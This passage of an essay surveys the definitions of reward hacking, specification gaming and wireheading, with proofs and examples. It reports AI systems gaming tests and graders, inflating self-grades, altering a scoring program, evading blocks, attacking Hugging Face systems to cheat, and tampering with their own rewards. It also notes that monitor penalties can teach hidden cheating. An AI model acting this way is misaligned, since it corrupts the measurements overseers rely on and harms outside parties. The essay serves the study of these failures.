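The formal result in Africa and Ting is easier to accept. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. An action that manipulates the measurement is always available and always gives a reward of 1, while no task-focused action gives an expected reward above some number r, which is less than 1. Let γ be the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that determines how much the agent values later rewards. Then:

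- Manipulating at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).
- Doing the task once, and then behaving in the most rewarding way, is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ).
- The difference is at least 1 − r, which is greater than 0.

The agent therefore maximizes its reward by manipulating at every step, however much it discounts future reward. This follows mostly from the assumptions, because no action can earn more than one that always gives the maximum reward. The proof doesn't show whether a real agent will discover that action during training.

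### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested this in their experiment with self-grading language models. The three tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each summary's score was an automatic measure of its overlap with a reference text. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

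The control condition used an outside grader. In the other two conditions, the model also graded its own answer. That grade was the reward in the self-grade condition and had no effect on the reward in the "honest" condition. These two conditions used the same prompts, so comparing them shows the effect of giving the model control over its reward, separately from the effect of asking it for a grade.

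The effect was largest for Llama's summaries, where the gap between self-grades and measured accuracy was roughly 0.37 wider when the grades set the reward than when they had no effect on it. Some of that difference probably comes from the summaries getting worse rather than the grades getting higher.

The gap of about 0.55 that remained in the honest condition may also overstate the model's overconfidence. A good one-sentence summary can get a low overlap score because it uses different words from the reference, so a model that graded it fairly would appear to be inflating. On the other tasks, which have clear right answers, grades in the honest condition were barely inflated or even slightly too low. Self-grading for reward still inflated the grades for film reviews by about 0.20.

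Mistral kept getting most of its arithmetic right while it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the manipulation as two sources of reward that add together. But in this condition the grade is the whole reward, so a correct answer earns nothing by itself. Perhaps Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and had no incentive to stop. This is also consistent with the proof, because a correct answer and nonsense earn the same reward if both get a perfect grade.

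Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three short tasks are not much to generalise from, and writing down a high number is about the simplest manipulation possible. Africa and Ting say that larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do so more subtly. They also warn that a model aware of its situation could inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy it. Their formal definition is based on the reward the agent observes, so this would not obviously count as wireheading.

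## The case for one broad category: specification gaming and reward hacking

Some researchers put all of these failures into one category and worry less about distinctions within it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The definition applies regardless of which part of the world the agent changed, so it covers both the circling boat and the overwritten counter. It also covers a student who copies a classmate's homework.

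### The flipped block

Their main example is a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded it for getting the bottom face of the red block high off the ground, which normally happens when the block is on another block. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. One reader wondered why it didn't also put the upturned block on the blue one, which would have raised the face further. Krakovna explained that the reward was a fixed bonus for getting the face above 3 centimetres, so stacking the blocks would have added no reward.

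The flip is a good sign if the arm is being used to test how well a learning algorithm finds reward, but a problem if someone wants stacked blocks. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as Move 37, which astonished experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol, and say they have no objective way to tell the two types of solution apart. Armstrong made a similar point with his government inspector example, though he still wanted to separate wireheading from other failures.

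They also use "specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. A simulated robot that was meant to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which worked only because of a bug in the simulator. They count the task as badly specified because the designers had made a wrong assumption about the simulator's physics.

Another common assumption is that the agent can't affect the specification. This may be true in a sealed simulation, but an embedded agent might be able to change its reward function or its users' preferences. A traffic system could satisfy its users by giving good directions, or it could nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Krakovna and colleagues therefore list reward tampering as one of three challenges in solving specification gaming, along with capturing the task in a reward function and avoiding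 mistaken assumptions.

### Two kinds of Goodhart's law

In 2019, Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, who also worked on the 2020 article, had instead treated gaming and tampering as parallel categories. They matched each to a different way Goodhart's law can operate when a proxy, U, stands in for the real goal, U*.

Gaming is "extremal" Goodhart. U and U* rise and fall together in ordinary situations, but by pushing U very high, the agent reaches unusual situations where they don't. In CoastRunners, following the track is a local maximum of the score, so small changes to the route don't improve it. Circling the lagoon is the global maximum, and it is nothing like the driving the designers had in mind when they chose the score.

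Tampering is "causal" Goodhart. Normally U* affects U, as when delivering a diamond raises the reward. But some other variable W affects U too, and the agent changes W:

U* → U ← W

W might be the parameters of the reward function, as in the rocks and diamonds grid, or the human feedback that trains it.

Usage is inconsistent, even between works by the same people. "Specification gaming" excludes tampering in the 2019 work and includes it in the 2020 one. Leike and colleagues use "reward hacking" for both tampering and other cases, while Gao uses both terms only for cases that don't involve tampering.

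The two arrangements are compatible, though. A commenter asked why tampering would still be a concern if people could capture the human idea of a task perfectly. Krakovna replied that someone would still have to implement the perfect reward function based on correct assumptions, and that the agent would have to not tamper with the implementation. The broad category then covers both gaming in the narrow sense, where the design fails, and tampering, where the implementation fails.

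The two kinds of Goodhart's law are harder to separate than they appear in the diagram. The targets in the lagoon raise the boat's score independently of its progress in the race, so the boat also fits the description of causal Goodhart. To exclude the boat from that category, we have to add that W must be part of the reward machinery and that floating targets are not part of it.

### When two rewards disagree

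Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the broad category a mathematical definition that needs no such boundary. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) the same under another. The two functions are "hackable" if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true reward, switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse.

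Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy is [1, 0, 0]. Cleaning only the attic then earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The proxy ranks the worse outcome higher, so it is hackable. A proxy of [1, 1, 0], which leaves out only the kitchen, is not hackable as long as the robot never leaves cleaning a room to chance.

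The proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic with probability one half is worth 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen, with certainty, is worth 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the attic policy above the kitchen policy, even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost all pairs of reward functions are hackable. If we allow all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random, a pair is unhackable only when one reward function gives every policy the same value or when both rank all policies identically. A constant reward is safe because there is nothing to optimise, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly is effectively the true reward.

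The proof is short for policies that can remember what they have done:

- Suppose two non-constant rewards never disagree. Some policy is then best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
- Tossing a biased coin at the start to choose between these two policies can produce any average value in between, depending on the bias.
- Take any third policy. Find the bias that matches its value under the first reward, and the bias that matches its value under the second.
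- If the two biases differ, a coin with a bias halfway between them beats the third policy under one reward and loses to it under the other. That contradicts the starting assumption.
- The biases must therefore be equal for every policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help. But with a finite list of policies, a nontrivial unhackable pair always exists.

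The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. It counts a pair as hackable even if the only disagreement involves behaviour that training would never produce. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, but the possibility that it might is enough to make its reward hackable. The theorem therefore shows that nearly every proxy could go wrong, but is little help in predicting which ones will.

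### Could a reward function forbid tampering?

Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the distinction between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise". They argue that a reward function could in principle prohibit every form of tampering, provided that the state of the world includes tampering's effects. For the program that writes to its own reward counter, if the state includes the memory cell, the designer can make the reward function subtract 100 points whenever the program has touched it. If the designer forgets this penalty, the failure looks like the boat's, because in both cases the reward function gives a high value to something nobody wanted.

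But in practice, hardware has to compute and deliver the penalty. A program that controls the cell storing the result can erase all of it, including the penalty. The designer can add a check on the cell, and then a check on that check, but must always decide which part of the world counts as the reward process. Everitt and colleagues need that decision before they can call anything tampering. Making it is extra work, but it also identifies what the designer should protect, which can't be learned from knowing that a pair of rewards is hackable.

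### Adding a baseline

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, objected that hardly any realistic proxy could meet the standard for unhackability. They also wanted to exclude reward functions that were never reasonable proxies, such as the exact opposite of the true reward. Their definition starts from a base policy, for example ordinary human driving. A proxy has to correlate with the true reward R in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimised for that proxy, does worse in truth than the base policy:

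J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars helped manage traffic, and the proxy was average speed. With human drivers, journeys are shorter when average speed is higher. But the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved quickly while everyone on the ramps waited.

This changes the definition. Hackability is a property of two reward functions, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues describe something a trained policy does, and they give a threshold for it. An agent that takes unearned reward but still beats the baseline isn't reward hacking in their sense. For example, Mistral's inflated grades wouldn't count as reward hacking if the model had been no better at arithmetic beforehand.

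Laidlaw and colleagues still don't distinguish gaming from tampering. In another of their test cases, a tomato-watering robot gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. They apply the same definition to this as to the blocked on-ramps, although Gao would probably call it input tampering.

### Recent cases in language models

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how much the choice of definition matters for current systems.

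In the simplest case, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins, as Rogero (2026) recounts in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train new models.

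In the second case, models wrote code to fit a faulty test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. A model could decline to submit anything, but some submitted code that passed every test, including the wrong one. Every frontier model tested gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of the paper's eight settings. In four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 percent.

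In the third case, from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to make a training program run faster. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on those tests, the model moved the work outside the part the evaluators were timing, so the measured time fell even though the program still did the work.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 interfering with the grader. In one run, the model altered the scoring program so that every answer received a perfect score. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one set of tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on another set, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring function there.

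All four are specification gaming in the broad sense of Krakovna and colleagues. If we treat the score as the reward, the narrower definitions sort them roughly like this:

| Case | Leike and colleagues | Gao | Armstrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | Gaming | Specification gaming | Not wireheading |
| Fitting code to a wrong test | Gaming | Specification gaming | Probably not wireheading |
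| Moving work outside the timed part | Gaming | Arguably input tampering | Probably wireheading |
| Altering the grader | Tampering | Reward function tampering | Wireheading |

The timing case is the hardest to classify. The clock works and the model doesn't tamper with it, which suggests gaming. But the case also resembles Armstrong's domes, which didn't alter the barometers either. Gao wouldn't call any of the four cases wireheading, because none of the models changed a reward signal on its way to the learning algorithm.

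METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. Its behavior in them is evidence of habits it presumably learned in training, where similar tricks did earn reward. Armstrong's definition fits this case fairly well, since a measurement channel doesn't have to feed a reward. Definitions based on changes to the reward process strictly apply only to the training.

METR also found cases that are ambiguous under any definition. On one task, the model often assumed the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking, while admitting that it wasn't clear whether the model was cheating.

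"Reward hacking" is now the usual term for the whole category. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview includes a "Note on reward hacking", and both METR and Rogero use the term for everything from exploiting a loophole to altering a grader. "Specification gaming" is now mainly a synonym. Dharna, Lu and colleagues, including Krakovna of Google DeepMind, write "reward hacking, also known as specification gaming" in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) switches between the two terms. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues prefer "specification gaming" for models already in use, because some people reserve "reward hacking" for exploits during training. Laboratories sometimes use neither term. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes "beyond its intended scope".

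### Do the remedies differ?

Rohin Shah thinks that distinguishing wireheading from specification gaming has little practical use. He would be surprised if anyone found a solution to all of wireheading that didn't also solve specification gaming, because he sees no feature that would let a solution work on only one of them. This was one reason his AI alignment newsletter seldom discussed wireheading. He allowed that some kinds of wireheading, such as reward tampering, have clear features and could have their own solutions, but he didn't expect them to be the major sources of risk.

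Africa and Ting write that the solutions to ordinary reward hacking and wireheading "differ fundamentally". In their view, fixing ordinary reward hacking requires a better specification of the reward, while fixing wireheading requires systems in which agents don't control their reward signals and can't gain control of them.

Africa and Ting disagree with Shah less than it seems, because what they call wireheading is close to the reward tampering that Shah treats as an exception. They are right about the clearest cases. Better scoring rules for CoastRunners wouldn't stop a program from overwriting its counter, and locking the counter wouldn't get the boat around the course.

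Many cases lie between the two. The robotic gripper fooled its human evaluators by hovering in front of an object, and human judgement can't be isolated from an agent that people have to watch. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues to help the evaluators judge depth. This improved the measurement without changing the goal or separating the agent from its evaluators.

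Dharna and colleagues themselves divide reward hacking by the repair it needs. Designers should revise the reward if it is flawed, and fix the environment if it has bugs or missing constraints. They call the boundary between these cases "necessarily fuzzy". In a StarCraft II experiment, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units and their shields. The agents let the shields regenerate to damage them again. After the researchers patched that exploit, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

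A remedy from Laidlaw and colleagues gives Shah some support. They subtract a penalty from the proxy reward when the agent spends time in situations the base policy rarely reaches. Without the penalty, the tomato-watering robot's median true reward was 2.35, below the base policy's 5.86. With the best version of the penalty, it rose to 9.17. The same method also kept the traffic cars from doing worse than the human baseline, so one remedy worked on both misleading observations and a flawed objective.

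But the penalty is part of the reward the agent receives. An agent that could overwrite its reward could overwrite the penalty too, so this method would still need some protection for the reward signal. So Africa and Ting's distinction does change what a designer has to build, but only in a fairly narrow class of cases.

For language models, protecting the grader is necessary but probably not enough. Rogero reports that making tests harder to exploit reduces reward hacking, but that models often look for another exploit when one is blocked. When Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried other commands to get around the block. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. A designer who treats gaming and tampering as unrelated could easily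 fix one and leave the model with a reason to try the other.

There is also some evidence that learning to game specifications can lead models to tamper with their rewards. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment that trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in less than 1 percent of trials, and the training sequence was artificial, so the result may not reflect ordinary development. Still, retraining the models not to game the earlier environments didn't eliminate the tampering.

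Some remedies target a model's tendency to cheat, whatever method it uses. Asking a model not to cheat is unreliable. On one task, o3 planned to reward hack in 80 percent of runs, and adding "Please do not cheat" left the figure unchanged. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to cheat less visibly, and suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then patching the scoring function. More recent training seems to have done better on at least one measure. In OpenAI's test of models facing difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.
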